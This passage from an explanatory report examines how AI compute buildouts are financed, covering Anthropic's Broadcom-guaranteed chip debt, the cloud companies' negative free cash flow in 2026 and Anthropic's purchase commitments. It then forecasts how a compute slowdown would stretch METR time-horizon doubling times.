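| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom makes up what they are still owed, reportedly up to $29 billion. The B lenders have no guarantee and get only what is left. Both of these risks contribute to the gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B. Epoch AI treats the gap as the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth.

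Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. At each site, a separate company borrows the money, builds the data center and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which leases the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or end the lease by paying a fee that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received the right to acquire shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. The Lake Mariner lenders still charge 7.75% interest, probably because construction could run late and Google's support is limited.

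Epoch AI concludes from these deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing, and the interest rates support this. Even if the guarantee accounted for the whole gap in rates between A2 and B, Anthropic would have paid only $660 million a year more on the A2 debt without it. That is less than 2% of its current spending on compute and infrastructure, a small increase for a laboratory growing fourfold a year.

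It is less clear how much lenders would provide without guarantees. Only 13% of the chip debt exposed them to Anthropic's credit risk without Broadcom's support, and the 8.5% interest they charged on that $4.5 billion is weak evidence of what they would charge on the full $34.5 billion. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would cost roughly $690 billion, and Broadcom would have to guarantee $600 billion to cover the same share. Its exposure would shrink as laboratories made their payments, but a guarantee that large would be worth much less to a lender.

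A slump bad enough to stop Anthropic paying would probably also hurt the guarantors, Broadcom through its sales of AI chips and Google through its cloud business, and it would lower the resale value of the chips. Lenders could then lose part of their protection when they needed it. Epoch AI also studied the laboratory whose revenue was growing fastest, so this case shows what lenders will do for a very successful borrower rather than for laboratories in general.

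### Cloud companies spend more than they earn

Until recently the big cloud companies could pay for data centers with cash from their other businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared cash spending on property and equipment at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Spending had been growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continued, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, making free cash flow (the difference between the two) negative.

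It happened on schedule. 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026) reports that the four largest cloud companies had a combined free cash flow of about −$25 billion in that quarter. Their cash capital expenditure was 108% higher than a year before, and their operating cash flow was only 10% higher. The table compares the results that 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, gives for each company with the quarter in which Epoch AI's trends would have taken it below zero:

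| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Expected to turn negative |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5bn | Around mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1bn | First quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1bn | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6bn | Third quarter of 2028 |

Alphabet turned negative two quarters earlier than Epoch AI's simple extrapolation implied, and Meta four quarters earlier. One quarter can mislead, and Alphabet's result included a $5.2 billion European Union fine, but it would have been negative even without the fine.

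A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, as all four companies in the table did, because a data center costs cash at the start and earns it back over years. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta also had more than $82 billion in cash and securities. But further growth in spending now has to come from savings, lenders or shareholders. In July, FactSet (2026) described the shift toward debt, share sales and leases, and The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. S&P, a credit rating agency, expects six large companies to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029.

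Investors have begun to react. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after it reported results, although revenue and adjusted earnings beat expectations. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12%, its largest one-day drop. Phillips concludes that the AI boom now depends on capital markets continuing to fund it.

So far the companies have barely cut their plans. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital expenditure by the four companies in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and guidance of $720 billion to $740 billion for all of 2026. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. That cut reflects a shortage of finished data centers rather than money, which supports Epoch AI's view that finance was not the limit in 2026.

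Analysts expect growth in spending to slow sharply after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth until 2030. But analysts' forecasts have been far too low before. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). Local opposition may also keep companies from spending money they have. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data center projects were canceled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

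### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Analysts sometimes take Anthropic's purchase commitments as evidence that rapid growth will continue. These commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

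The schedule points to one more year of very fast growth, then much slower growth. Anthropic spent about $21 billion on compute and infrastructure in the twelve months to September 2026, so the $70.7 billion due over the following year would be a 3.3-fold increase. The remaining $381 billion due by the end of 2030 averages $117 billion a year, only 1.7 times the coming year's amount. Anthropic will surely sign more contracts, and the total leaves out some expected compute payments, but the existing contracts don't support a forecast of fourfold growth beyond 2027.

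Anthropic's revenue also has to grow for it to meet these commitments. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in the next twelve months, even before staff costs. Payments due in later years average 1.7 times current annualized revenue. Meeting the commitments looks easy if revenue keeps growing at anything like its recent pace, since it rose 47% in the third quarter. It would be very hard if growth stopped, although the company also has a large cash reserve.

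AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) notes that nearly a quarter of the commitments are conditional or cancelable, but the binding contracts could distort research spending in a downturn. A laboratory that must still pay for its chips can save only on salaries and new purchases, so compute would take a larger share of its budget even if its managers would prefer to keep the researchers.

### Why fourfold growth has to end

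Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that has been rising. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the whole industry.

For the world's stock of AI compute to quadruple every year, the amount of new compute installed each year would have to quadruple too. Chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective a year, so spending would have to grow about threefold annually (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI considers plausible for 2027, the world would spend $3 trillion in 2028 and more than $9 trillion in 2029, which is over a quarter of the current US economy. Epoch AI concludes that such spending growth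 is feasible only if AI itself starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Cunningham and colleagues mention a similar argument by their coauthor Basil Halperin that AI research could "run out of GDP".

Slower growth in spending would not stop progress. If spending follows Vanguard's nearly flat path, chips keep improving by 30% a year, and companies retire no chips, the stock of computing would still double in 2027 and grow by about half in 2030. Laboratories could also keep using their existing chips to run experiments and train new models.

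### What a slowdown would do to progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates the effect on progress. The paper measures progress by METR's time horizon, here the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model starts with two assumptions:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

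C is the compute used for training, E is experimental compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency. F is some function that turns effective training compute into a time horizon. The second line comes from the idea-production model, with experimental compute as the only input to research. Because both the horizon and compute grew steadily in the past, the paper infers that the horizon rises by a constant percentage γ (gamma) for each 1% of extra effective compute. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then:

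growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

The evidence for a constant γ comes from two families of openly released models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but hardly in their algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, with γ about 0.45, though the gains became somewhat smaller for the largest models. With a return to research (λ ÷ β) of 0.95 and compute quadrupling every year, the formula gives a horizon that doubles about every seven months, which matches the trend. If compute only doubles every year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and the horizon takes 14 months to double.

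The forecast applies this rule to spending plans that OpenAI had made by September 2025, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the milestone would come seven years later than the trend suggests. The delays are longer for harder milestones because the slowdown starts before AI reaches them.

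The results depend heavily on what happens at the top of the curve. In a version where γ falls as models get larger, as the two families weakly suggest, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. The spending plans are just as uncertain. OpenAI made them before the 2026 surge in revenue and capital expenditure, and if the slowdown started two years later, more of the milestones would stay on the old trend.

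### If researchers or AI labor matter more

Including human researchers in the forecast hardly changes it, because their number is growing slowly compared with chips. In the paper's check, labor has two thirds of the weight in research, but the number of staff grows only 1.6-fold a year.

AI labor could make much more difference because it can grow far faster. Suppose research depends equally on labor and experimental compute, and AI agents increase the labor tenfold every year. The same formula then gives these doubling times for the time horizon:

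| What drives research | Growth of compute | Horizon doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | Fourfold a year | 7 months |
| Experimental compute alone | Twofold a year | 14 months |
| Compute and fast-growing AI labor | Twofold a year | 9 months |

Most of the slowdown disappears in the last case. But agents also run on chips, so to get ten times the labor from twice the compute, a laboratory would have to make its agents do the same work with a fifth of the compute each year, or keep moving chips to them from other uses. If AI labor grew only as fast as the supply of chips, the original result would return. Tenfold growth in labor would also help very little if researchers and experiments were strong complements, since there would be too few chips for the agents' experiments.

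The paper excludes, by assumption, the more extreme possibility that AI labor improves algorithms fast enough to sustain an acceleration without more compute. If research feedback passed the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, spending growth would no longer be a good guide to capability growth, and the forecast would no longer apply.

Progress in 2026 fits the compute-only model poorly. If compute alone drove research, the doubled pace of improvement that METR estimated at Anthropic would require compute to grow about 16-fold a year instead of fourfold. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew a little over fourfold, while chip rents rose. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI assistance, which the compute-only model leaves out. This conflict is uncertain because METR's range starts at 1.1 times the earlier pace, and an acceleration that small would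 need no special explanation.

The year also provided no test of the forecast's main prediction, because compute spending did not slow. The prediction will be tested when a leading laboratory's compute grows much more slowly for a year or two while its agents keep improving. This slowdown would begin around 2028 under OpenAI's old plans. Anthropic's spending would slow from late 2027 under its existing contracts, unless it signs more.
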